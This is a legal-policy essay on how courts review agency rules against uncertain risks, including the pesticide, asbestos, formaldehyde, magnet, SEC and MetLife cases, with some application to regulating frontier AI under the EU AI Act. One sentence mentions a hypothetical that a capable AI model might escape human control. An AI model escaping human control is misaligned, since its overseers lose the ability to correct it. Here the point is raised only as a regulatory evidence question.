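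In *American Trucking Associations v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2002), industry challengers argued that the EPA couldn't know what standard was "requisite" without first identifying a safe level of particles. Judge David Tatel rejected this argument. If the EPA had to measure every risk before acting, he wrote, it would have to leave dangerous pollutants unregulated until it understood them completely, which would defeat the purpose of a margin of safety. The Clean Air Act requires protective standards even for risks that nobody can quantify. The EPA also didn't have to find a safe level and then subtract a margin, as long as it included a margin of safety somewhere in its reasoning and explained how.

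The EPA had set an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic meter. Studies with statistically significant results came from places with averages of 16 to 21, so the limit was just below the lowest level with strong evidence of harm. Environmental groups also wanted a tighter daily limit, and the EPA's own risk model predicted that one would save lives. The agency distrusted the model because it assumed that a daily limit would lead states to cut pollution every day of the year. Tatel deferred to that judgment as well. A margin of safety allows an agency to be cautious but doesn't require it to adopt the most cautious estimate available.

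### When Congress sets the safety factor

Congress has sometimes set the safety margin itself. Before 1996, the EPA usually took a dose of pesticide that seemed harmless in animals, divided it by 10 in case people are more sensitive than animals, and divided by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 added another factor of 10 to protect infants and children. If 100 milligrams was harmless in rats, the limit would be 0.1 milligrams instead of 1. The EPA may use a smaller factor only if "reliable data" show that it would be safe for children.

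In 2001 and 2002 the EPA set limits for seven pesticides without the full factor, using 3 for four of them and no extra factor for the rest. The NRDC and a group from the Northwest sued. In *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008), Judge Pregerson accepted much of what the EPA had done. He held that computer models, which the agency had used to estimate pesticides in drinking water, can be reliable data, particularly since nobody can sample the whole country's water. He also let the agency go ahead without studies of effects on the developing brain, even though it had told the manufacturers to carry them out.

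The EPA lost on three pesticides because it had not explained its choice of numbers. It had said that young animals seemed no more sensitive than adults, but not why this supported a factor of 3 or 1 instead of 5 or 8. Judge Ikuta, dissenting in part, objected that the NRDC had never raised this point with the agency and that the EPA had followed established scientific practice. A factor of 3 has a rationale, since it is roughly the square root of 10, or half of a tenfold factor on a logarithmic scale. But the majority thought that Congress had made the full tenfold factor the starting point and that the agency had to justify any departure from it.

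### The worst case without permission

The fisheries agency in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023) had no such instruction. The Endangered Species Act requires an agency to use the best data available and to ensure that any action it authorizes is "not likely to jeopardize" a protected species. The fisheries agency was assessing whether lobster gear endangered the North Atlantic right whale, which gets tangled in the ropes. Where the data were unclear, it chose assumptions that favored the whale, because a congressional committee had written in a 1979 report of giving species the benefit of the doubt.

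The D.C. Circuit held that a committee report couldn't add a presumption missing from the statute. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who also wrote the opinion on MDI, read "likely" to mean what will probably happen, and distinguished the best available data from the most pessimistic reading of them. In his view, Congress says so when it wants an agency to err on the side of caution.

Combining several cautious assumptions can greatly distort an estimate. Suppose an agency estimates how many whales get caught, what share of them die, and what share of the deaths involve American gear. If it doubles its best estimate of each, the final figure will be eight times its best estimate. But extinction is permanent, and under *Ethyl*'s reasoning that severity would have lowered the probability the agency had to show. The word "likely" did not allow this. Drafters of a US bill on frontier AI would face the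 same choice, because a law against "likely" catastrophes would probably not cover one with a 1 percent chance.

### Precaution in the EU courts

European courts treat precaution as a general principle of EU law, so an institution can rely on it even where the legislation doesn't mention it. The leading case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The EU withdrew its approval in 1998 out of concern that resistant bacteria would spread to people and make related medicines useless. An EU scientific committee had found no immediate danger to public health, and the manufacturer sued.

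In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance held that an institution may act before a risk is fully proved if the scientific data available at the time adequately support it, but may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. The court upheld the EU's ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed. It held that the EU did not have to wait for patients to fall ill and could depart from its scientific committee's advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific weight.

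Later judgments limit this principle. Italy had banned a genetically modified maize under a regulation that allowed emergency measures only where a serious risk was "evident". In 2017 the Court of Justice held that Italy could not use precaution to relax that requirement, reasoning that resembles *Maine Lobstermen's*. In 2018 the General Court, the renamed Court of First Instance, upheld restrictions on three insecticides that threatened bees. It canceled most of the restrictions on a fourth, fipronil, because the European Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting and of doing nothing.

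Similar arguments would arise over the EU AI Act of 2024. The act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a term that covers reasonably foreseeable, large-scale harm to public health and safety. The Commission can evaluate such a model and, if the results raise a "serious and substantiated concern", ask the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

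Under *Pfizer*, the Commission wouldn't have to wait for an attack if its tests showed that a model gives accurate help with several difficult steps in making a dangerous virus. The test results would probably be enough to show that the risk is more than hypothetical. The company could reply that a laboratory test is weak evidence of what criminals can do, but the Commission would only need a reasonable scientific answer. Its case would be weaker if it relied entirely on a theoretical argument that any sufficiently capable model might escape human control. It would then need experiments in which models had shown some of the relevant behavior.

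The Italian case suggests that judges would also hold the Commission to the words "serious and substantiated", which may set a higher standard than *Pfizer*. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would need stronger evidence to take a model off the market than to order further safeguards.

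## Product and chemical bans struck down for thin evidence

American laws on consumer products and industrial chemicals let an agency act against an "unreasonable risk" and mostly lack the precautionary wording of the Clean Air Act. Courts have usually read "unreasonable risk" to mean that the severity of an injury, multiplied by its likelihood, must outweigh the harm the rule does to manufacturers and consumers. The agency therefore needs evidence on how likely the injury is, how well the rule would work and what it would cost, and courts apply the substantial-evidence test to all three.

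### Swimming-pool slides

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972, and the agency's first standard covered swimming-pool slides. Adults who went down headfirst sometimes hit the bottom of the pool and were paralyzed. The CPSC found no more than 11 such cases in six years, with more than 350,000 slides in use. The pool industry estimated a slide user's risk at about one in 10 million, lower than the average person's risk of being killed by lightning.

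The standard required new slides to carry signs warning of paralysis. It also recommended deeper water under large slides. Because small children might climb those slides and drown, it required a chain across the ladder. Aqua Slide, which had made 95 percent of the slides in use, challenged these parts of the standard.

In *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. CPSC* (1978), the Fifth Circuit thought even a one-in-10-million risk of paralysis could be unreasonable if a standard would reduce it without making slides much scarcer or less useful. But the CPSC had not shown that its standard would do so. The agency had never tested the warning signs the standard required. A member of the industry committee that drafted the standard had tested an earlier version of the sign for two days and reported that few readers did more than glance at it. The committee's consultant had tested the required ladder chain on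 his neighbors' children at his backyard pool.

For its evidence on costs, the CPSC relied on a staff report predicting that the industry would lose 20 percent of its sales over six years. The agency released the report after the comment period had closed, so critics had no realistic chance to rebut it. The court set aside the signs, the chain and the installation advice, and left the rest of the standard in force.

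Judge Wisdom agreed with the result because of the cost evidence, but he thought his colleagues had asked for too much proof that the signs would work. He believed the theory that some adults will read and heed a warning needs little or no testing, and that a rule only has to reduce a risk, not eliminate it. His reasoning seems right about the signs but is less convincing about the chain, which would have been easy to test properly and was supposed to keep children from drowning.

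### Formaldehyde foam

In 1982 the CPSC banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools. The foam, which installers pumped into walls, gives off formaldehyde gas. Residents had complained of sore eyes, coughs and headaches, and an industry research institute had found that the gas caused nasal cancer in rats.

The agency's cancer estimate combined two sets of data. Measured formaldehyde levels averaged 0.08 ppm over the nine years after installation in 1,164 homes with the foam, compared with 0.03 ppm in 103 homes without it. In the rat study, researchers exposed 240 animals to an average of 14.3 ppm for six hours a day, five days a week, and after two years 103 of them had nasal tumors. That dose was almost 180 times the average in homes with the foam. A computer model extrapolated from it to household levels and predicted that nine years in a home with the foam would add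 between zero and 51 in a million to a person's risk of cancer.

In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit struck down the agency's ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had estimated the cancer risk using formaldehyde measurements from 1,164 homes. Of these, 827 belonged to people who had complained about the foam, and the agency had not tested a random sample. The CPSC also relied on laboratory tests of foam-filled panels, which led to a similar upper estimate of 37 in a million. But the laboratories had tested only nine panels, after storing them for months under black plastic in an open carport, which the judges thought resembled a house with no heating or air-conditioning.

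The court also held that one study of 240 rats could not support such a precise estimate. It wrote that the predicted risk would have changed "drastically" if 20 more or 20 fewer rats had developed tumors. The court also considered the agency's separate finding on irritation inadequate because it did not show how likely the symptoms were at the levels found in most homes.

The argument about the rats is hard to defend statistically. With 20 fewer or 20 more tumors, the rate would have been 35 or 51 percent instead of 43 percent. If the true rate was 43 percent, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 100. If the predicted risk is proportional to the number of tumors, the upper estimate would have changed from 51 in a million to 41 or 61, which is not a drastic change. Extrapolating from 14.3 ppm to 0.08 ppm introduced much more uncertainty, and using more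 rats at the same dose would not have reduced it.

A panel of 16 government scientists had also judged the study valid and advised agencies to presume that formaldehyde could cause cancer in people. Ashford, Ryan and Caldart (1983), in *A Hard Look at Federal Regulation of Formaldehyde*, concluded that the CPSC had acted well within its authority in evaluating the cancer risk. They criticized the EPA and OSHA, which had the same evidence and declined to regulate. The industry cited 11 studies of about 10,000 workers, none of which found a significant excess of cancer. The judges themselves recognized that these studies could easily have missed the risk. A risk of 51 in a million would produce only about half an extra case among 10,000 people.

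The court's defenders have a better argument about the homes. The CPSC was trying to estimate the risk in an average house with the foam, but most of its measurements came from houses where something seemed to be wrong. Canadian figures in a footnote to the opinion suggest how much this could matter. Foam-insulated homes that had been the subject of inquiries averaged 0.054 ppm, randomly selected homes with the foam averaged 0.040, and homes without it averaged 0.034. By those figures, the foam added 0.020 ppm in the homes that had drawn inquiries but only 0.006 in the randomly selected ones. The CPSC objected that the Canadian researchers had ignored the age of the foam, which strongly affects how much gas it releases, so the comparison is rough. Still, an error of that size in the exposure estimate would matter far more than a difference of 20 rats.

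The CPSC asked for a rehearing and said the ruling contained significant factual and legal errors. According to the CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*, the Solicitor General decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court but said this did not reflect disagreement with the merit of the ban. In October the CPSC (1983) still considered the foam hazardous. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen in 2004, which supports the CPSC's inference from rats to people but does not show how dangerous the foam was.

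### The asbestos ban

Asbestos was a much better-documented hazard, since studies like those cited in *Reserve Mining* had linked it to cancer in workers. In 1989, after ten years of work and a review of more than 100 studies, the EPA banned most asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later. The ban would cost about $450 million to $800 million, or between $2 million and $4 million for each of the 202 lives.

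In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the EPA's ban on asbestos products. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the agency restrict a chemical that posed an unreasonable risk, but required it to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". The court held that the EPA had not shown that its ban met this standard.

The EPA had compared a ban with no further regulation under the act. It had considered labels and stricter workplace rules, but had not calculated how many lives they would save or at what cost. It saw little point in doing so because it believed no exposure to asbestos was safe. The judges replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. They held that the EPA should start with the mildest option on the act's list and work upward, estimating the costs and benefits of each, and could ban a product only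 if no milder option would be adequate.

The average cost per life also hid large differences between products. By the EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million each. Banning asbestos shingles would cost at least $23 million and save about a third of a life. The agency said further lives saved after 2000 helped justify such costs, but it had not estimated how many.

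The strongest part of the EPA's case concerned brakes and similar products, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved. The judges said they would have been tempted to uphold this part if only the agency's figures had been in dispute. But mechanical engineers the EPA had commissioned could not say whether substitutes would be safe. The main worry was replacement brakes for older cars, whose braking systems were designed for asbestos. The agency had not estimated how many people might die in crashes as a result. It had also declined to evaluate the cancer risk from substitutes for asbestos pipe, although it conceded that making PVC pipe might be about as dangerous to an individual as making asbestos pipe.

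The EPA lacked direct measurements of exposure for some products, so it used figures from similar activities. It announced this method only after its public hearings had ended. These figures raised the estimated benefits of the whole rule by about 40 percent and accounted for almost 80 percent of the estimated benefits for gaskets.

The objections about brakes and late disclosure seem fair, and the EPA could have met them with a few more studies and another round of comments. The requirement to evaluate every milder option was much harder to meet, since the act listed seven types of restriction and the rule covered many products. The judges did defer to the EPA on some scientific questions, such as its decision to treat all types of asbestos as equally dangerous. According to the EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*, the ban survived for a few products, including flooring felt and some kinds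 of paper, and for new uses of asbestos. Rothschild (2024) writes that the agency gave up using the act to ban chemicals after this defeat, and that people long considered the law a dead letter.

### Magnets and window blinds

A court struck down the CPSC's rule on small, powerful magnets in 2016, but the agency later corrected it. Companies sold these magnets in sets of 100 or more as desk toys. If a child swallows two, they can clamp the intestine between them and cut off its blood supply. In 2014 the agency limited the size and strength of magnets in such sets. It estimated that the limits would prevent about 900 injuries a year and save $28.6 million.

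In *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2016), the Tenth Circuit reviewed the agency's estimate of injuries from a type of magnet. The agency had based its national estimate on 86 emergency-room reports. Only nine clearly involved that type of magnet. The other 77 "possibly" did, because they contained phrases such as "magnetic ball". The majority objected that the true figure could be anywhere from 90 to 900 injuries a year. It also faulted the agency for saying almost nothing about teachers and scientists who used the magnets in their work.

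The dates of the reports were also a problem. The reports ran from January 2009 to June 2012, and by July 2012 the CPSC had persuaded ten of the 13 leading sellers to leave the market. Sales totaled 2.7 million sets from 2009 to 2012, then fell below 25,000 a year. Incidents reported directly to the agency fell from 52 in 2012 to two in 2014. The majority thought the CPSC had not explained why it still needed the rule.

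The CPSC had said the earlier period was the best guide to a market without its intervention. Judge Bacharach, dissenting, found this reasonable and pointed out that nobody had objected to the dates during the comment period. Later events support him, since magnet injuries had fallen while the rule was in effect and surged after the court struck it down.

The agency issued a new rule in 2022. This time it based its main estimate only on cases that clearly involved the magnets, which came to more than 700 treated injuries a year and a cost to society of $51.8 million. It calculated the cost of the doubtful cases separately, at $167.9 million, and used that figure only to show how large the benefits might be. It estimated that the rule would cost $2 million to $35 million a year, so the benefits exceeded the costs even on the least favorable assumptions. The rule also exempted magnets sold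 only for education, research or industry.

In *MagnetSafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025), hobby groups objected that the data still did not show how strong each magnet was or whether a child had swallowed one or several. The Tenth Circuit upheld the rule anyway. Emergency doctors don't usually record such details, and the CPSC had admitted the limits of its data. Hospital admissions accounted for $41.7 million of the $51.8 million, and a single weak magnet is unlikely to put a child in the hospital. The court took Scalia's view of substantial-evidence review in both magnet cases, so an especially demanding test does not explain why the 2014 rule failed.

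The CPSC lost again in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. CPSC* (2023), over a rule on custom-made blinds, whose cords can strangle young children. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule because the agency had not given the public a proper chance to comment on the incident data behind it. The court also found that the cost-benefit analysis contained errors and that the deadline for manufacturers was arbitrary.

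### The 2016 chemicals law

Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, largely in response to *Corrosion Proof Fittings*. The EPA must now decide, without considering costs, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, the agency must restrict the chemical enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable. Congress also removed the words "least burdensome", so the EPA no longer has to rule out milder options before choosing a stricter one.

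When choosing among restrictions, the agency must still consider the cost-effectiveness of its rule and of at least one main alternative. Before it bans a use of a chemical, it must also consider, as far as practicable, whether safer and feasible substitutes will be available. The amendments removed the heaviest burden that the Fifth Circuit had imposed, but Congress kept the substantial-evidence test, so an agency that ignored evidence about dangerous brakes or revealed its exposure figures too late could still lose.

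The first appeals court decision on a restriction under the amended act went against the EPA for regulating too little. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes *Yurok Tribe v. EPA*, in which the Ninth Circuit sent the agency's 2024 rule on decaBDE back in May 2026. DecaBDE is a flame retardant that persists in the environment and builds up in living things, and the act has a special provision for such chemicals. The EPA had chosen not to regulate it in treated sewage, wastewater, solid waste and recyclable goods. The judges held that, under the special provision, the agency could not justify that choice by pointing to low exposure. They also rejected its argument that regulation would cost too much, because it had cited no studies that isolated the effect of decaBDE and had not considered alternatives. The challengers wanted a stricter rule, and they won under the same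 substantial-evidence test that companies had used to defeat bans.

The Toxic Substances Control Act lets members of the public petition the EPA to regulate a chemical and sue if it refuses. The trial judge then considers the evidence afresh instead of deferring to the agency. In one such suit, a federal judge in California found in 2024 that fluoride at the level recommended for American tap water posed an unreasonable risk of lowering children's IQ, and ordered the EPA to respond. Beveridge & Diamond report that the Ninth Circuit had sent the case back to the trial court by the end of June 2026. Even if the judge's finding survives, it is little guide to how courts will review the agency's own findings.

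Two cases in the Fifth Circuit bear more directly on bans. One concerns the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, and the other concerns its 2024 ban on chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States. The court had not decided either case by the end of June 2026, though it had heard argument on methylene chloride more than a year earlier. The asbestos argument, on June 1, focused on whether the challengers had standing, so the court could resolve that case without saying much about the evidence.

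### Types of defect

The gaps in these cases fall into four main types, although several of the rules had more than one.

| Defect | Examples | What could have fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Foam measurements mostly from homes with complaints; magnet injuries from before most sellers left the market | A random sample, or an explanation of why the older data were still a good guide |
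| One study bearing the whole weight | The rat study of formaldehyde; the two-day test of slide signs | A second study, or a good reason for acting without one |
| Ignored alternatives | Milder restrictions on asbestos, and the dangers of its substitutes | Estimates for the main alternatives |
| Undisclosed data | The report on slide sales; the borrowed asbestos exposure figures; the incident data on blinds | Another round of comments |

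Failure to disclose data is the easiest defect to avoid, since the agency already has the data and only needs to publish it in time. Unrepresentative data can take much longer to fix. The agency published its second magnet rule almost six years after the court rejected the first.

An agency may have to rely on a single study if running another would be impractical or unethical. In *Aqua Slide*, the Fifth Circuit left some room for an agency in that position, suggesting that expert opinion alone might have been enough to support the ladder chain requirement if the chain had been impossible to test.

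## Rules struck down for their economic analysis

In the asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit could insist on cost figures for each product because the Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to weigh costs. Under other statutes, the EPA may not consider cost when setting national air standards, and OSHA doesn't have to balance it against the benefits of a limit on a toxic substance. For many of its rules, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, must consider whether the rule will promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". Challengers can't sue to enforce the presidential orders that require most agencies' cost-benefit analyses, but if an agency chooses to rely on such an analysis, a serious flaw in it can make the rule arbitrary.

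### When a statute only says "appropriate"

The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate power plants' hazardous emissions, such as mercury, only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA made that finding on health and environmental grounds and said cost was irrelevant. It expected its rule to cost $9.6 billion a year. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Implications of Michigan v. EPA for Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants*, the agency could put a dollar value of only $4 million to $6 million a year on the reduction in hazardous pollutants. But the equipment that captures those pollutants also captures fine particles, which kill many more people. Justice Kagan included the reduction in fine particles and concluded that the rule's benefits could exceed its costs by as much as $80 billion a year.

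In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), five justices held, over Justice Kagan's dissent, that the EPA could not ignore cost when deciding whether regulation was appropriate. Justice Scalia wrote that no regulation is appropriate "if it does significantly more harm than good", and he counted any disadvantage as a cost, not just the expense of compliance (Gibson Dunn 2015). The majority did not require the EPA to put a dollar value on everything, and it did not decide whether the agency could count reductions in fine particles as a benefit. The Court also accepted that the phrase "appropriate and necessary" does not require agencies to consider cost in every setting (Faegre Drinker 2015).

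In *Michigan v. EPA*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grossman (2015) argues that all agencies must now pay some attention to cost, and that this could be a "sea change" for financial regulators. This claim goes further than the Court's decision, which interpreted one provision of one law. But the decision does make it risky for an agency to call cost irrelevant unless its statute clearly says so. The EPA considered cost the following year and again found the regulation appropriate.

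### Elections for company boards

The SEC had lost its best-known case about economic analysis four years earlier. Before shareholders elect directors, a company sends them a ballot listing the candidates its current board has chosen. A shareholder who wants to propose someone else normally has to prepare and mail separate materials. In 2010 the SEC voted 3–2 to make companies include some shareholders' candidates on the company's ballot. To qualify, a shareholder or group had to have held at least 3 percent of the voting power for three years. The SEC expected the rule to save these shareholders money and improve board performance. Two business groups sued.

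In *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down the SEC's rule on shareholder nominations of directors. Judge Douglas Ginsburg objected first that the SEC had not estimated what companies would spend to defeat shareholders' candidates. The Chamber of Commerce had reported that recent contests cost $4 million to $14 million at larger companies and $800,000 to $3 million at smaller ones. The SEC answered that directors might decide not to fight, but it had no evidence that directors ever did so. It also said that few shareholders would qualify to nominate anyone, which does not affect the cost of each contest.

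The SEC could easily have made a rough estimate of the total cost. It expected shareholders to use the rule at about 45 ordinary companies a year. If all 45 resisted, the Chamber's figures imply a total cost of between $36 million and $630 million. That range is very wide, but Ginsburg faulted the agency for failing even to "hazard a guess".

The SEC also assumed different numbers of contests in different parts of its analysis. In discussing savings on printing and postage, it cited predictions from letters that shareholders would use the rule often, including one of nominations at hundreds of companies. But it assumed nominations would be rare when it discussed the cost of fighting them. It never estimated how many contests under the rule would replace ones that shareholders would have run anyway. It also did not adequately address the concern that union and public pension funds would threaten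 to nominate directors to win concessions, such as better benefits for workers, that did nothing for other shareholders.

The SEC also applied the rule to mutual funds, where one board often oversees a whole family of funds and meets once for all of them. A dissident elected to the board of one fund could force that fund's board to meet separately. The SEC replied that this would happen only if shareholders elected a dissident. Ginsburg called that an "unutterably mindless" reason, because it amounted to saying that the rule would have no costs if no one used it successfully.

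Ginsburg's treatment of the research is harder to defend. One study submitted to the SEC found that companies where dissidents won seats did 19 to 40 percent worse than their peers over the next two years. The SEC discounted this and other unfavorable studies, citing later research and problems with the studies' methods, and relied on two favorable ones. Ginsburg found those two "relatively unpersuasive" but did not explain what was wrong with the SEC's reasons for discounting the others. The Supreme Court was much more forgiving ten years later in *Prometheus*, when it let the FCC interpret two unfavorable studies in its own way. The SEC's rule would probably have failed anyway because the agency made inconsistent assumptions about how often shareholders would use it.

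### The Fifth Circuit and the SEC since 2023

Business groups have more recently taken their challenges to the Fifth Circuit. In 2023 the SEC required companies that buy back their own shares to file quarterly reports of each day's purchases and explain why they made them. A buyback can mean the shares are cheap, but it can also raise earnings per share just enough to trigger an executive's bonus. The SEC said it could not quantify many of the rule's effects and asked the public for data.

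The challengers suggested that the SEC use academic databases to see how often executives' pay depended on earnings per share, repeat a British study that counted how many buybacks triggered bonuses, or examine how investors had reacted in countries that already required more frequent disclosure. The agency admitted that it had considered none of these approaches.

In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. SEC* (2023), a case about a stock buyback rule, Judge Jerry Smith agreed with the SEC that it does not always have to quantify a rule's effects, even when it can, because Congress told it to "consider" those effects and left the method open. He read *Business Roundtable* narrowly, as a case in which the SEC had offered little more than speculation. But the SEC's only reason for not quantifying the buyback rule's effects was that nobody could calculate them, and it had ignored comments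 explaining how to do so. Smith distinguished *Prometheus* because the FCC in that case had asked for better data and received none.

Smith also held that the SEC had not shown improper buybacks to be a "genuine" problem. The SEC had argued that even if most buybacks were harmless, investors were uncertain about companies' motives. Smith answered that the importance of an uncertainty depends on the probability and magnitude of what people are uncertain about. Opponents of a rule against an unprecedented disaster could quote this to demand an estimate of the disaster's likelihood, while the agency issuing it could quote the same passage to emphasize the disaster's magnitude, which would be far greater than that of undeserved bonuses.

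The court gave the SEC 30 days to fix the rule and refused to give it more time. When the SEC missed the deadline, Smith canceled the rule in December 2023. Thirty days is very little time to analyze new data and take comments on the results.

The Fifth Circuit struck down another set of SEC rules in 2024, on advisers to private funds, but that decision was about the agency's legal authority. Its next ruling on economic analysis concerned two rules that the SEC had adopted at the same meeting in October 2023. One required reports on the lending of securities, and the other covered short sales, in which an investor sells borrowed shares hoping to buy them back more cheaply. Most lending of shares supports short sales, so the rules overlapped. The SEC adopted the lending rule about 75 minutes before the short-sale rule. It included the lending rule in its analysis of the short-sale rule, but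 left the short-sale rule out of its analysis of the lending rule because the short-sale rule was still a proposal at that point.

Judge Cory Wilson called this approach a "short-cutting fiction" in *Natl Assoc Priv Fund Mgr v. SEC* (2025). He told the SEC to quantify the combined effect of the two rules but left both in force in the meantime. He stressed that he was not saying when agencies must do this in other cases. Miller reports in *SEC Eyes Changes to Short Sale Rule After Hedge Funds' Court Win* that the SEC's chairman then planned to "evaluate" the rules, though Congress requires some form of short-sale reporting.

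### Benefits without a number

The SEC lost these cases mainly because it failed to use data it could have obtained. The D.C. Circuit has been more lenient when nobody could offer a good way to measure a rule's benefits.

Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have raised money by selling minerals that end up in ordinary products. In 2010 Congress ordered the SEC to make companies investigate and disclose their use of these minerals. The SEC estimated that companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion initially and at least $200 million a year after that. It did not estimate how much violence the rule would prevent.

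In *National Ass'n of Manufacturers v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit accepted the SEC's decision not to quantify the benefits of its conflict minerals rule. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet recounts the court's reasons in *conflict mineral disclosure unconstitutional, DC Circuit rules* (2014). The benefits would occur in a distant war about which little reliable information existed, the SEC had no expertise in the subject, and Congress had already decided that the rule was worth having. The court added that even a good estimate of lives saved would be pointless, because weighing lives against dollars is an "apples-to-bricks comparison". That last argument is weak, since agencies regularly make such comparisons, as the EPA did when it calculated a cost per life saved for its asbestos ban.

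The court struck down one part of the SEC's conflict minerals rule, but on free-speech grounds, according to Cooley's *Key Part of SEC's Conflict Minerals Rules Struck Down on First Amendment*. The court held that the government could not make companies state publicly that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

A year earlier, in *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), the D.C. Circuit had taken the same approach to a rule meant to help prevent financial crises. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had required more investment funds to register and report data. The industry complained that the commission had not quantified the data's value in preventing a future crisis. The court replied that the law doesn't require agencies to "measure the immeasurable", although the commission's statute did require it to consider costs and benefits.

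### MetLife and the next financial crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators. The council could place a large company that wasn't a bank under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve if "material financial distress" at the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". In December 2014 it voted 9–1 to do this to MetLife, a large insurer. The decision applied to one company, so it was not a rule, but courts review such decisions under the same arbitrary-and-capricious test they apply to rules.

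The council assumed that MetLife was already in distress and identified two ways the trouble could spread. Investors and banks to which MetLife owed money could suffer losses, and MetLife might have to sell assets so quickly that their prices would collapse and hurt other firms holding the same assets. MetLife objected that the council had never considered how likely the company was to become distressed.

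The NRC had made the opposite mistake with fires in cooling pools, estimating the probability but not the damage. If distress at an insurer would cost the economy $500 billion, a yearly chance of 1 in 50 makes the expected loss $10 billion a year. A chance of 1 in 5,000 makes it only $100 million, and stricter supervision might well cost more.

In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the council's designation of MetLife, relying on the council's own 2012 guidance. The council had said there that it would use three kinds of evidence, including a company's debts and existing regulation, to "assess the vulnerability" of the company to distress. In MetLife's case, it used all of its evidence only to judge the effects of distress. Under *Fox*, the council could have changed its approach if it had admitted doing so and given good reasons,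 but it insisted that nothing had changed. Collyer did not hold that a regulator must always estimate the probability of a disaster, and the council would have been in a much stronger position on this point if it had never published the guidance.

Collyer's second objection was that the council had not projected any losses. The guidance required damage severe enough to harm the broader economy, and in her view "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". The council noted, for example, that holders of $30.6 billion in certain MetLife-backed securities "could sustain losses", but did not say how much they would lose or which firms would then be in trouble. It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, meaning assets that lenders could keep if MetLife failed to pay. The council reasoned that lenders would sell this collateral and push down prices, so the danger would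 only move from one channel to the other. Collyer pointed out that it had not quantified the danger in either.

The council had also refused to consider what stricter supervision would cost MetLife. Collyer held that *Michigan* required it to consider that cost, because the statute required the council to consider other "risk-related factors" that it deemed appropriate. MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make the company more likely to fail, and the council had not answered. This part of the ruling seems the most open to dispute, because "appropriate" in that statute describes which additional risk factors the council should consider, whereas in *Michigan* it described the decision to regulate.

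Treasury Secretary Jack Lew defended the council's work as thorough. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife 'Fatally Flawed;' Government Vows Appeal* (2016), he said the ruling left one of the world's largest financial companies with less oversight than before the crisis.

On appeal, the council argued in its *Brief for Appellant* (2016) that the statute allows for the inherent uncertainty of financial crises and that its guidance had not promised an estimate of likelihood. The Constitutional Accountability Center's brief for current and former members of Congress (2017) agreed that the question was whether distress at MetLife could threaten the economy, not how likely that distress was. The *Academic Experts in Financial Regulation Amicus Brief* sided with MetLife, arguing that any system of risk regulation has to consider likelihood. The government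 dropped the appeal in 2018 under a new administration, so the D.C. Circuit never decided the question. The council promised in 2019 to assess both likelihood and cost before future designations, but withdrew that promise in 2023.

### Break-even analysis

An agency that can't estimate a disaster's probability can still calculate how much its rule would have to reduce that probability to be worth the cost. This is called break-even analysis, and White House guidance from 2003 recommended it for rules with important benefits that nobody can quantify.

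Suppose a rule would cost $2 billion a year and aims to prevent a $1 trillion disaster. The rule pays for itself if it cuts the yearly probability of the disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points ($2 billion divided by $1 trillion). If it also brings $500 million a year in other benefits, preventing the disaster has to cover only the remaining $1.5 billion, and the threshold falls to 0.15 points.

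How demanding the 0.2-point threshold is depends on how likely the disaster would be without the rule.

| Yearly probability without the rule | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | One-tenth |
| 1 percent | One-fifth |
| 0.5 percent | Two-fifths |
| 0.2 percent | All of it |
| 0.1 percent | Impossible, since removing all of it is worth only $1 billion a year |

The calculation therefore still requires a judgment about probability. An agency that believes the yearly risk is around 1 percent has to defend that estimate and explain why its rule would remove a fifth of the risk. The threshold also depends on the cost of the disaster, which may be just as hard to estimate. At $10 trillion, the threshold would be only 0.02 percentage points. A critic could fairly object that any rule looks worthwhile if the agency imagines a large enough disaster.

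No decision described here tested a break-even analysis, so it is hard to say how much one would help in court. It would at least give judges more than the CFTC did. It would probably not satisfy a judge who, like Collyer, wanted to know how the damage would happen, unless the agency also described the steps leading to the disaster and which of them its rule would interrupt.

### Whether courts should demand numbers

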